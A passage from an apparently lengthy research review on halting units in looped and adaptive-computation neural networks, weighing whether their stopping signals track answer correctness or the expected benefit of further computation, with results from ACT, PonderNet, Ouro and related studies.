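|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hopeless | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Improvable | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If the loss is the usual negative logarithm, the network gives the right answer a probability of 95% on the trivial input and 5% on the hopeless one. On the improvable input, the probability rises from 14% to 82%. Someone relying on the network would badly want to tell the trivial input from the hopeless one, but the prediction loss does not train the halting unit to do so.

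Only the prior, then, determines the signal for the trivial and the hopeless input. If the prior gives the first step a probability *g*, the total loss for both is lowest when λ₁ equals *g*. With *g* = 0.2, the ideal network would take a second step 80% of the time on each input, although the step helps neither. On the improvable input, the ideal signal also depends on the weight of the prior, β. With *g* = 0.5, the ideal signal is 0.14 when β = 1 and practically zero when β = 0.01, the value Banino and colleagues used.

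Other ways of training on the same loss give the same result. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* describes a halting unit trained by reinforcement learning. The network samples one stopping step per example, and the reward is the negative of the loss at that step. If every step has the same loss, every choice gets the same reward, so on average the unit learns nothing from the reward.

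In a real network, the halting unit applies the same weights to every input, so its signal on a hopeless input also depends on what it has learned from others. If hopeless and improvable inputs produce similar states, both will get extra steps. The losses also change during training. As *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* points out, the stopping probabilities also determine how much each loop's prediction counts in training, so an input may be improvable partly because the network has learned to run longer on it. The derivative describes how training pushes the halting unit at one moment, while the rest of the network is changing too.

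### The price of a step in ACT

The gradient that Graves derived for ACT has a similar form. Raising a halting signal slightly, at any step before the last, moves the same amount of weight from the last step to that one. The gradient is

(rise in loss per unit of weight moved) − τ.

The first term is an estimate from the slope of the loss at the current average. It has two parts, one for the prediction at the current item and one for the state the network carries to later items. τ is the penalty for each step. If moving weight to the earlier step would raise the loss by more than τ per unit, training lowers the halting signal and the run tends to lengthen. Otherwise, training raises the signal.

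Suppose the three invented inputs are questions with two possible answers, the first halting signal is 0.5 and τ is 0.01. Ignoring the carried state, the gradient is about 1.82 for the improvable input and −0.01 for the other two. ACT therefore pushes the network equally hard to stop early on the trivial input and the hopeless one.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of decisions about spending computation around 1990. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. Stopping has a value of zero, so a program should stop when no available computation has a positive value.

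Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, applied the idea to the board game Othello. The program repeatedly chose the computation whose expected benefit most outweighed the time it would take, and moved when no computation was worth the time. It ignored any position whose evaluation could not change which move looked best. It played only eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, but it won six of them and examined about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of the standard program's 4.6 million.

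A player with only one legal move gains nothing by thinking about it, whether the position is winning or lost. Similarly, a network gains nothing from more computation on either trivial or hopeless inputs. In PonderNet's derivative, ℓₜ − Cₜ is the expected benefit of continuing, and the prior acts roughly as a penalty for continuing.

The match is only approximate. PonderNet's Cₜ is based on the network following its own later halting signals, which may be poor, whereas the theory assumes optimal continuation. The usual prediction loss also rewards growing confidence in an answer that was already the most probable. Raising the right answer's probability from 60% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.41, but in Russell's program a computation that left the choice unchanged would have no value.

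How far ahead the calculation looks also matters. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) discusses a rule that assumes at most one more computation. This rule tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes several computations. Suppose the losses after three steps are 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2. A rule that looks one step ahead stops after the first step because the second doesn't reduce the loss. PonderNet's derivative includes the third step, so if the second halting signal is 0.5, the expected loss from continuing is 1.1 and training favours continuing. Ouro's second training stage bases its target on the latest loop's improvement, so it would favour stopping after the second loop, just before the one that reduces the loss.

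*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trains a video question-answering model directly on the trade-off between accuracy and computation. The halting unit's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each extra loop. The penalty is small enough that correcting a wrong answer always increases the reward. If the model would be right at every depth, or wrong at every depth, the best choice is to stop immediately. TRM's unit also learns from correct answers, but its target on a puzzle the network never solves is to keep going. Training a halting signal on correctness therefore does not by itself make it a judgement of correctness.

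### Graves's experiment with Wikipedia text

Graves provided the earliest evidence from real data that stopping time can differ from uncertainty. The networks predicted the next byte, roughly the next character, of raw Wikipedia text, including punctuation and formatting tags. Each network had one recurrent layer of 1,500 cells and read sequences of 500 bytes. Graves trained 20 networks at each value of τ and measured their error on the training text, because the networks could not overfit it.

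Error rates were similar with and without ACT and across values of τ, although the networks with ACT seemed to learn from slightly less data. They took far fewer steps per input than on Graves's synthetic tasks.

The networks consistently took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. Graves suggested that they were using the time to predict the next word or clause. They also took extra steps at the opening brackets of formatting tags. Computation did not increase on two ID numbers whose digits the network could not predict, although the prediction loss and the entropy of the output were both high.

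Longer stopping times at spaces could reflect uncertainty, because the first letter of a new word is hard to predict. But the network also took longer at full stops, where the next character is nearly always a space and so is easy to predict. ACT can learn this through its gradient, because the state carried forward affects later predictions, and extra work at the end of a sentence can improve predictions several characters later. At the ID numbers, uncertainty was high but the network did no extra computation. For a random digit, the best possible loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, however many steps the network takes. Graves therefore hoped that computation time might distinguish structure from noise better than loss or entropy could.

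The halting unit took no longer on the digits of the ID numbers, which is what the spending view would predict. A unit that simply took longer whenever the network was likely to be wrong would have taken longer on them. But the evidence is a plot of one network reading one passage, and Graves reported no average over many ID numbers. The network could also have learned that digits following a particular tag need no extra work, without detecting anything about its own progress.

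The extra steps at full stops also had little effect on accuracy, which makes it hard to show that the network was using them well. Later language models have had the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that a 140-million-parameter model trained to run three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight. Choosing when to run longer can therefore improve predictions only slightly, which leaves a halting unit with a weak training signal for learning to make that choice.

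### When learners stop studying

A defender of the self-assessment view can accept all the mathematics. Judging whether another step will help requires information about the network's progress, and using that information could itself count as self-assessment. People seem to make this kind of judgement when they study.

Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people keep studying an item while they feel they are learning it quickly, and stop when the perceived rate of learning approaches zero. The rate can fall that low because they have learned the item, because they have absorbed all they can for now, or because the item is too hard. These are very different states of knowledge, but they lead to the same decision, as the trivial and hopeless inputs do.

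The rival theory was that people study an item until they believe they know it well enough. Under that rule, someone could study an unlearnable item forever, which psychologists call labouring in vain. TRM's halting unit follows this kind of rule, so if the network can't solve a puzzle, only the limit on loops should end the run.

Metcalfe and Kornell tested the two theories by having 19 people study Spanish translations of English words at their own pace, in three rounds. When participants stopped studying a word, they rated how well they had learned it out of 100. If they were studying until they knew a word, most ratings should have been close to 100. Most were lower, and in the second and third rounds they were spread across the whole range. People stopped soonest on words they rated very high or very low, and studied longest on those they rated in the middle.

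Study time also rose with the gain in a person's rating between first seeing a word and stopping (the correlation was 0.40 across 283 observations and averaged 0.27 within participants). This is only indirect support, because nobody measured the perceived rate of learning during study, and more study would tend to produce larger gains under either theory. The spread of final ratings is better evidence against the rival theory.

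Metcalfe and Kornell (2003) found in *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time* that people gave the most time to items of medium difficulty. When the experimenters controlled study time instead, people performed best if the medium items got the most. Easy items produced quick gains that soon levelled off, while medium items produced smaller gains that continued for longer.

These experiments make it hard to deny that deciding how to spend effort can be metacognition. The perceived rate of learning is a judgement about one's own processing, and it is closer to Proust's cues than a check of whether an answer is right. But it differs from confidence, and Metcalfe and Kornell stress that it need not correlate with how well people think they know the item. Their participants could express both judgements, the first by stopping on a word and the second by rating how well they knew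 it. A halting unit outputs a single number, and if that number represents the prospect of improvement, an observer can't recover the network's chance of being right from it.

### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement is only about whether to call estimating a difference in loss between steps "self-assessment". Both sides can agree that ACT, PonderNet and Ouro train their halting units on such differences. For someone who wants to use the halting signal as a monitor, the name matters less than whether the signal identifies wrong answers.

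Other questions are empirical, such as whether the halting unit uses the computation itself to estimate the benefit of continuing or relies on input features that usually indicate extra loops will help. Either method could lead to the same reward.

A halting signal may also carry some information about correctness by accident. The video model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* gives its halting unit three measures of confidence in the offered answers and five measures of change since the previous pass. Confidence helps the unit decide whether to keep computing, since an answer that is already almost certain has little room to improve. A signal trained only to save computation could therefore still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

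The results from Wu and colleagues are a problem for the view that halting is only a decision about spending computation. Their halting units gave the most loops to the tokens with the highest remaining loss, although tokens with intermediate loss benefited more. A possible explanation is that the unit has no access to the actual next token, so it has to estimate the benefit of more loops from the state. If the tokens that more loops would improve have similar states to those they wouldn't, the unit will give loops to tokens that don't benefit. On that explanation, the unit allocates computation poorly, but it need not be assessing the model's answers.

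The derivation also leaves out networks trained on correctness. HRM combines the two kinds of signal. Q_halt estimates whether the current answer is right, but the network decides whether to continue by comparing Q_halt with Q_cont, and it stops when Q_halt is higher. Accurate values of both would be near zero on a puzzle that HRM will never solve and near one on a puzzle it has already solved. The difference between them would be similar for both puzzles, but Q_halt alone would be enough to tell them apart.

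If halting is only a decision about spending computation, a network should run longer on inputs where further loops help more. Stopping time should increase with the number of steps a problem requires, as long as the network can make use of them. It should rise and then fall as the network's error rate on the inputs increases, with short runs on inputs the network almost always gets right and on those it almost always gets wrong. If stopping time instead kept rising through the inputs it almost always gets wrong, that would fit the self-assessment view better.

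If halting is only a decision about spending computation, whether stopping time predicts correctness should depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose a network takes an extra step on exactly the inputs that the step can improve, and is then right on 82% of them. It stops early on the rest, and is right on 95% of the trivial inputs and 5% of the hopeless ones. On a test with no hopeless inputs, short runs are right 95% of the time and long runs 82%, so answers from long runs are less likely to be right. If the test has as many hopeless inputs as trivial ones, short runs are right only half the time, and answers from long runs are more likely to be right. A halting signal that ranked answers equally well on both tests would count against this view.

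The halting signal could still contain information that the output probabilities do not. Two answers with 70% confidence look the same to an observer who sees only those probabilities, even if another loop would improve one and leave the other unchanged. If halting is only a decision about spending computation, the signal may distinguish these two answers, but it should add little about which answers are right once the observer knows the output's confidence.

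The losses of ACT and PonderNet don't reward a model for putting its halting signal into words. If a model could report the signal anyway, an accurate report would indicate whether more computation would help. It would be a mistake to ask the model how sure it is, because "no more loops needed" is equally accurate for a trivial question and a hopeless one.

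## Whether stopping time follows difficulty

On either view of halting, a network should run longer on problems that require more steps, provided it can use the extra steps. Small networks trained on tasks with a countable number of steps mostly do, but looped language models tested on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty barely run longer on the harder ones.

### Tasks with a known number of steps

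On the parity task, Graves measured difficulty by the number of non-zero entries in the vector. Without ACT, the network got almost 40% of vectors wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, so it clearly needed the extra computation. With a moderate penalty on steps, stopping time grew roughly linearly with difficulty, and it generally grew faster when the penalty was lower. When the penalty was too high, stopping time stayed flat and errors rose sharply with difficulty.

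In the logic task, each vector encoded a chain of one to ten logic gates, such as AND and XOR, which the network had to apply in order. Stopping time rose gradually from five gates to ten, as expected. But it was surprisingly high on the shortest chains, so a long run did not always mean a hard problem. Some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Graves suggested that the networks had learned two methods, one that handles up to about five gates as a single operation and another that works through longer chains step by step. In networks without ACT, errors rose abruptly after five gates, which fits this explanation.

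Stopping time matches the required steps most clearly on the addition task. The network received numbers of one to five digits, one number at a time, and output the running total. Networks with ACT solved the task perfectly at every penalty. For most of them, stopping time grew roughly linearly with the number of digits, and in the most efficient ones each extra digit added about one step, as in addition by hand. Because these networks made no errors, their stopping times followed the required steps but carried no information about mistakes.

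Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity problems with 1 to 48 non-zero entries and tested it on longer ones with 49 to 96. Its accuracy was almost perfect and it took about five steps on average, while ACT did no better than chance. They contrast this with the roughly three steps PonderNet took on the standard task. However, that average comes from a separate experiment with 64-entry vectors, and two networks can settle on different step counts for the same problem, so the longer vectors may not explain all of the increase. PonderNet also can't have been handling one entry per step, because five steps were enough for dozens of entries.

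### Longer paths and later digits

*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) adds ACT to recurrent networks that process images. In the PathFinder task, each image contains two discs and two long curves made of short segments, and the network decides whether the discs are at the ends of the same curve. In a second task, it marks the route through a maze. The halting unit makes one decision for the whole image.

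The networks trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments. Nine-segment curves usually took four to six steps, while 24-segment curves, which were not in the training set, took up to nine. The better network was right on 86% of these longer curves, where guessing would give 50%. On mazes larger than any in training, stopping time correlated strongly with the length of the correct route. The better network solved 87% of the 19 × 19 mazes but only 50% of the 25 × 25 ones. Because larger mazes had both longer routes and more failures, it is hard to tell whether stopping time followed route length or the chance of failure.

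Veerabadran and colleagues also tried an untrained stopping rule on a third network, halting it once its state was changing less than a tenth as much as at the start. With this rule, the network did no better than chance on the longer PathFinder curves. They suggest one reason is that an output can be stable but useless. For example, in its first steps on a maze, the network steadily labels every pixel as off the route.

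*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tests PonderNet-style halting on individual tokens. Its one-layer looped transformers add two numbers with the digits in reverse order, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32 + 81 = 14 and the model writes the units first. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits was more than 99% accurate on numbers of up to 34 digits. A version that always ran 40 loops learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer sums, though that result comes from one training run.

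Longer answers took more loops, and later digits stopped later than earlier ones. Each digit's state changed mostly within a short range of loops, during which the right digit became readable from the output. The halting signal rose after that. This suggests that the halting unit responds to the computation being finished, although Ibrahimli and colleagues note that they observed the pattern without intervening to test it.

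The extra loops reflect the model's method more than the task. When the model writes a digit, it has already written the earlier ones, so it can work out the carry from the previous column alone. If that column contains 3 and 8 and the answer digit is 1, the carry must be 1. A model that could go straight to the relevant column would need the same number of steps for every digit. These models receive no position information, so they may need the extra loops to find the column.

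Stopping times can also follow difficulty without a trained halting unit. In the fixed-prior models of *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, outputs stayed uncertain for more loops even on expressions harder than any in training, so a rule that stopped the model once its output was confident would have let it run longer on them.

### Eight looped language models

Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight released models from four families: four versions of Ouro, LoopUS, and three models without halting units (Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo). Their prompts included word problems, arithmetic, harmful requests and 270 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They measured five things:

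- whether the model's state comes to rest during the loops;
- when each token settles, meaning the first loop after which the preferred token no longer changes;
- which loop best predicts the next token of the prompt;
- whether attention heads, the parts of the model that look up earlier tokens, change their roles between loops;
- whether the model recovers from random noise in its starting state.

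Most tokens settled very early. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, which make up six of the eight models, 76–89% of the tokens in the generated answers settled at the first loop. Between 73% and 88% of the change in the output probabilities came after the token had settled, so the later loops mostly strengthened an existing choice. In LoopUS, 33% of tokens settled at the first loop and 96% had settled by the second. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, with 90% settled after eight to eleven of its 16 loops.

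Problem difficulty made almost no difference. Between MATH levels 1 and 5, the average number of changes in the preferred token differed by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of tokens whose state settled differed by less than three percentage points. The halting signal of the smaller base Ouro model peaked on average at loop 4.15 for level 1 and 4.23 for level 5, and the other Ouro models showed no trend. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the preferred token changed an average of 1.3 times with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

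The other measurements also suggest a fairly fixed routine. Attention heads kept their roles in every model, and in Ouro the small changes between loops were nearly the same for every prompt. The base Ouro models predicted the prompt best at the third or fourth loop, near the four used in training, and got worse after that. The Thinking versions were usually best at the first or second loop. This test measures how well the models predict a given text, not how well they solve problems. On benchmarks, Mishra and colleagues found that the larger Thinking model gained 13 percentage points from its third loop.

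Noise four times as large as the starting state made Ouro and LoopUS produce broken or unrelated text. Even noise fifty times as large had little effect on the other three models, which receive the prompt again at every loop. Noise had opposite effects on the halting units of Ouro and LoopUS. From the third loop on, the halting signal was above 0.5 for 22–44% fewer tokens in the larger base Ouro model and for 25–54% more tokens in LoopUS. If the LoopUS unit were assessing the answer, it should not have become more likely to stop as the noise damaged the prompt.

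Olszowiec and colleagues also compared when tokens settled and when the halting unit "fired", meaning the first loop from which its signal stayed above 0.5.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B | Ouro 1.4B Thinking | Ouro 2.6B Thinking | LoopUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token settles (average loop) | 1.79 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 1.51 | 2.05 |
| Halting unit fires (average loop) | 5.86 | 4.78 | 5.58 | 4.71 | 18.66 |
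| Gap | 4.07 | 3.34 | 3.82 | 3.20 | 16.62 |
| Loops run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

On this measure, Ouro's unit fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the token had settled. The method exaggerates this delay. The Ouro models ran for six loops but were trained with at most four, and on average their units fired after the fourth. The measure also requires a single signal to pass 0.5. This is stricter than Ouro's exit rule, which adds up the stopping probabilities. A signal of 0.4 at every loop would never pass 0.5, but the cumulative probability of stopping would reach 64% after two loops. In Ouro's second training stage, the target for a single signal never exceeds 0.56, which is only just above the threshold.

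Ouro's training also rewards some delay in halting. The prediction loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident in a correct token, so a halting unit trained on that loss should often continue after the predicted token has stopped changing.

### One decision per problem or one per token

A parity or maze network makes one stopping decision for the whole problem, so any extra work has to show up in the number of steps before it stops. A language model spreads its work over all the tokens of a written solution. Suppose it runs four loops per token and takes 100 tokens to solve an easy problem and 400 to solve a hard one. It runs 400 loops on the easy problem and 1,600 on the hard one, but the average is four loops per token for both.

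Averaging over all tokens can also hide an effect that occurs on only a few. Many tokens in a solution only copy a number or close a bracket. Suppose 2% of the tokens in an easy solution and 5% in a hard one involve a real decision, and the preferred token changes two more times on each of these than on the others. The averages would then differ by only 0.06 changes per token, which is consistent with the difference of less than 0.08 that Olszowiec and colleagues found. Their result rules out a large effect across all tokens, but not a strong response on a small number of them.

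Wu and colleagues found that halting units gave more loops to tokens with a higher remaining prediction loss. Gan and colleagues found that Ouro's halting unit stops later on deeper chains of statements. In *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) let an image network stop separately at each position, and it spent more computation on areas that looked like objects. The pattern was surprisingly close to where people look, although where people look is not a measure of difficulty.

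Zhu and colleagues wanted Ouro to choose its number of loops for each example as well as for each token. However, the halting unit's training compares losses one token at a time and does not involve the difficulty of a whole problem. Researchers can still make one stopping decision per problem, but what the stopping time means depends on how they make it. Pagadala read Ouro's signal at the last token of multiple-choice questions, and warns that this adapts a unit trained for token-by-token prediction. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) describes stopping a whole sequence based on the average certainty of its tokens. A rule based on the least certain token had worked badly because one hard token at the end could force the whole sequence to run every loop.

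The two groups of networks also differ in how much they need the extra steps: parity networks failed without them, but most of the language models had usually settled on their final token after one loop. When another loop changes little, a halting unit has little useful computation to allocate. In an extreme case from *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, a 44-million-parameter model stopped after one loop on every text, ran 3.4 times as fast as with four loops, and predicted equally well. Its early stops showed only that the extra loops made no difference, not that it had judged the texts to be easy. Extra loops matter more in Ouro, because even if 90% of tokens settle at the first loop, a 300-token solution contains 30 that don't, and one wrong digit among them can make the answer wrong.

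### Required steps and human grades

The MATH levels are human grades, and people may find a problem hard because it needs an unusual idea rather than many steps. Difficulty for people also differs from difficulty for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures difficulty by the share of a chosen set of models that fail, so a problem's measured difficulty depends on which models are in the set.

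Ouro's response to MATH level is flat even though its internal states probably contain information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear classifiers (probes) on the internal states of 60 language models. On competition mathematics, the probes' estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty grades. Difficulty based on models' own performance was much harder to read from the states. If looped models are similar, a halting unit could probably respond to the human grade, but training would reward this only if extra loops help more on higher-graded problems.

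This result fits the self-assessment view less well than the view that halting is only a decision about how much computation to use. Models almost certainly make more mistakes on level 5 problems than on level 1 problems, so stopping time should have risen if it followed the chance of error. The evidence is limited, though, because a wrong final answer can come from a single bad token, which would barely change the average stopping time.

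### Input length as a confound

In most of the tasks where the number of steps is known, harder inputs are also visibly bigger. A parity vector has more non-zero entries, a sum has more digits, and a large maze fills a larger image. A halting unit could estimate this size at the start and never monitor the computation. PathFinder partly avoids the problem because its training images are all the same size, but longer curves still cover more of the image. Graves's logic results are harder to explain this way, since some networks ran longest on the shortest chains.

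*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a looped transformer trained with the same objective. One chooses the number of loops for each token before the first loop, without monitoring its progress, and the other decides after every loop whether to stop. Both learned to use more loops on more complex problems without difficulty labels.

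The version that sets its number of loops before running any can't base that number on monitoring them. Its number of loops still followed complexity more closely than that of the version that sets it as it runs. In text generated from a synthetic language, the rank correlation between the number of loops and the number of multiplications, one measure of complexity, was 0.65 for the first version and 0.49 for the second. A strong correlation between stopping time and difficulty is therefore not evidence that a network is assessing its own progress.

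Moosa and colleagues found other differences that did depend on monitoring. Decisions made in advance relied on fixed features of the input's structure, while decisions made step by step followed the state of the computation more closely and needed fewer loops for the same performance. With both kinds, the models spent extra loops on problems larger than those in training and still failed, whereas PonderNet succeeded on long parity vectors.

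### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would change the number of required steps while keeping the length and appearance of the input the same. Carries in addition make this possible:

- 15,555 + 24,444 = 39,999 has no carries;
- 15,556 + 24,444 = 40,000 has a carry out of every column except the first.

The two sums differ in one input digit and have answers of the same length. If the model writes the answer in the usual order, without any working, the answer's first digit depends on the last column. A halting unit that responded only to length would stop at the same loop on both sums, while one that followed the computation should run longer on the second if the model works through the carries one column at a time. Ibrahimli and colleagues compared accuracy on sums with short and long carries but did not compare stopping times in the same way. For mazes, the equivalent test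 would compare routes of different lengths within a single grid size.

The network, the penalty or prior, and the exit rule and its threshold would also have to stay the same, since each can change the stopping time on its own. In a language model, the comparison should use the stopping time at the token where the model has to give its answer, rather than an average over a long solution.

The test should also include problems that need the same number of steps but that the model gets wrong at different rates. The self-assessment view predicts that the model will run longer on the problems it gets wrong more often, even where more loops would not help.

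## Whether the halting unit knows more than the output shows

A halting signal could rank right answers above wrong ones and still be redundant, because the output probabilities also carry information about the quality of an answer. If their entropy or the gap between the top two probabilities predicts correctness as well as the halting signal does, the signal gives no reason to think the network has a separate internal estimate of how good its answer is.

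In one sense, the halting signal can't contain any information that the output lacks. Ouro's halting unit and output layer read the same state, a list of 2,048 numbers, and the output layer converts it into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. Someone with all the scores and the layer's weights could normally work backwards to the state and compute the halting signal from it. It is more useful to ask whether the signal contains information that simple summaries of the output miss.

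### Stopping well depends on the states

PonderNet's stopping probabilities also weight the training losses, so the halting unit shapes the sequence of states that the loops produce. Popescu and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that if such a model stops badly, the cause could be the rule that picks a loop or the states available to it.

To separate the two, they trained some models without a halting unit, using the loss

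total loss = Σₜ πₜ × ℓₜ,

where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after loop *t* and the weights πₜ are the same for every input. Uniform weights count all six loops equally. Geometric weights with *g* = 0.3 give 30% to the first loop, 21% to the second and so on, with the remainder on the sixth. After training, they added untrained readouts, such as stopping once the margin, the gap between the two highest answer scores, passes a threshold.

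The task was to evaluate expressions with up to ten operations in arithmetic modulo 23, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 22. For each method, Popescu and colleagues found the lowest average number of loops that reached a given accuracy. The results below are averaged over training runs and are for geometric weights or a geometric prior.

| Loss weights in training | Exit rule | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 98% accuracy |
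|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Fixed | Same number of loops for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Set by a linear halting unit | Halting signal | 2.80 | not reached |
| Set by a two-layer halting unit | Halting signal | 3.58 | not reached |

With uniform weights, the margin needed 2.19 loops for 95% accuracy and the linear halting unit 4.49.

The second row complicates the margin's apparently clear advantage. Models trained with fixed weights reached 95% accuracy in 2.50 loops without adaptive stopping, fewer than the halting units needed on their own models. The fixed-weight models had better early states. One model trained with a halting unit solved only 76% of the problems even when it ran all six loops, while a fixed-weight model solved all of them, and no exit rule could have made up that difference.

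A fairer comparison uses the same states for every readout. Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new halting units to them. On the fixed-weight models, the new units came close to full accuracy with far fewer loops, so a halting unit can learn to stop well. On models originally trained with a halting unit, the new units did no better than the old ones, even with two layers instead of one. Simple readouts were competitive with the new units on the good trajectories, which suggests that much of the information needed for stopping was easy to read without training.

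The gap was much smaller on an easier task, finding the parity of strings of up to 40 bits. With geometric weights, stopping on the top probability gave 99.0% accuracy at 1.24 loops, and a linear halting unit gave 98.8% at 1.42.

### Twelve comparisons on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues also tested the released Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In these tests, every readout received the same states. The researchers used validation questions to choose the best untrained readout and all the thresholds, then compared that readout with Ouro's halting unit on held-out questions.

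The untrained readout was more accurate and used fewer loops in three of the twelve comparisons, and the halting unit did both in two. In another, they were equally accurate but the halting unit used fewer loops. In the other six, the more accurate method used more loops; this was the halting unit in four and the readout in two. On OpenBookQA, for example, the larger model scored 43.4% at 3.78 loops with its halting unit and 41.6% at 2.63 loops with the readout. Most of the accuracy differences were below one percentage point and came from single runs, so the overall result is close to a draw.

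An untrained readout can use information other than the output. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the selected readout measured how much the model's internal state had changed since the previous loop. Only one of the three readouts that won on both counts used the output, by stopping on the top probability. The results are therefore better evidence that stopping doesn't require a trained unit than that the output contains everything the unit detects.

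On the Thinking versions, the halting unit beat all seven untrained readouts in four of twelve settings. This is somewhat better than it looks, because if all eight methods had been equally good, the halting unit would have come first in only one or two.

### A preference that depends on the threshold rule

Each of these comparisons depends on how the researchers chose the thresholds. Pagadala tested how much this matters in a pre-registered study, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for success before opening the test set. The test set had 8,517 multiple-choice questions, 4,750 from the three main benchmarks and the rest from two benchmarks not used in development. The model, Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters, made one stopping decision per question.

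Pagadala compared Ouro's halting unit with a probe trained to predict whether the current answer would stay the same through the fourth loop. The probe's inputs included the top probability, two entropy measures, the length of the text and the halting unit's cumulative stopping probability.

Two rules determined the thresholds on development data. The lenient rule allowed any threshold that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The strict rule also required the upper end of a statistical estimate of the accuracy loss to be at most one point. Under each rule, the selected threshold was the allowed one that saved the most loops.

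| Threshold rule | Share of loops saved by the probe | Share saved by Ouro's unit | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (main test) | 0.239 | 0.186 | +0.053 (0.049 to 0.057) |
| Lenient | 0.337 | 0.359 | −0.022 (−0.026 to −0.018) |

The probe saved more under the strict rule and the halting unit saved more under the lenient one, but neither comparison was at equal accuracy. Under the strict rule, the probe lost an average of 0.39 percentage points of accuracy on the test set and the halting unit lost 0.08, so some of the probe's extra savings came from giving up accuracy. Its advantage also came mostly from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA. Under the lenient rule, five of the six combinations of method and benchmark lost more than the permitted one point.

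The probe was not shown to be better than a much simpler method that needs no training, which measures the KL divergence between the answer probabilities of successive loops. Under the strict rule, this method saved 23.8% of the loops. The difference from the probe was 0.125 percentage points, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.65. Pagadala singled out this method after seeing the test results, and does not claim that the two are equivalent.

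Readouts that used only the current loop's answer scores did worse. Stopping on top probability, margin or entropy saved between 0.170 and 0.179, slightly less than Ouro's unit. A readout based on how much the raw answer scores changed between loops saved only 0.162, so comparing two loops didn't help by itself. But the KL readout needs the outputs of two loops, and someone who sees only the final output doesn't have both, so "what the output shows" depends on whether the observer can see the intermediate outputs.

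The probe also failed on one of the unfamiliar benchmarks, Social IQa. It halted after two loops on 1,785 of the 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell from 43.32% to 40.05%. Ouro's unit lost no accuracy there, but it saved less than 3% of the loops. On the other unfamiliar benchmark, PIQA, the probe lost less than one point. Pagadala does not explain why it failed on Social IQa.

The ranking of methods can change again in another setting. In SanSi, Gan and colleagues found that Ouro's unit stopped more efficiently than rules based on confidence or KL divergence.

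### Efficient stopping and added information

These experiments measure how many loops an exit rule saves and how much it reduces accuracy. Two rules can be equally efficient even if their signals contain very different information about errors.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 70% confidence after the first loop, and gets 70 right. Further loops change nothing. The halting signal is 0.9 for the right answers and 0.6 for the wrong ones. A rule that stops at 60% confidence and a rule that stops when the halting signal exceeds 0.5 are equally efficient, because both stop after one loop on every question. But only the halting signal distinguishes the 30 wrong answers from the right ones.

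A halting unit can also be more efficient without helping to find errors. Suppose half the questions reach their final answer at the first loop and the other half at the third. Confidence is always 70%, and 70% of the final answers in each half are right. A unit that could tell the halves apart would cut the average from three loops to two without losing accuracy, which no confidence threshold could do. Its signal still wouldn't help find wrong answers, because they are equally common in both halves.

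A halting unit can be efficient without providing information about the input. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, a model stopped after one loop on every text, so its stopping time could not distinguish between texts.

A test of added information would ask whether the halting signal predicts errors once the output confidence is known. If *c* is the confidence and λ the halting signal, the signal adds information when

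P(right | *c*, λ) differs from P(right | *c*).

A researcher could fit one predictor of correctness to the model's confidence alone and another to both the confidence and the halting signal, then compare their AUROCs on new questions. The result would depend on how confidence was measured, since a weak baseline could make an uninformative halting signal look useful.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) shows how poorly early confidence can predict whether an answer is right. Two models, with four and eight loops, answered questions about stored facts with about 80% accuracy when they ran every loop. When they were stopped once their average confidence in the answer tokens reached 50%, they ran for only 1.2 to 1.3 loops, and their accuracies fell to 4% and 1%. A threshold of 99% was much more reliable. Of more than 70,000 cases in which a model's answer was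 wrong after its final loop, only seven ever reached that threshold. A halting signal might therefore improve on confidence at the first loop but add nothing to it at the last.

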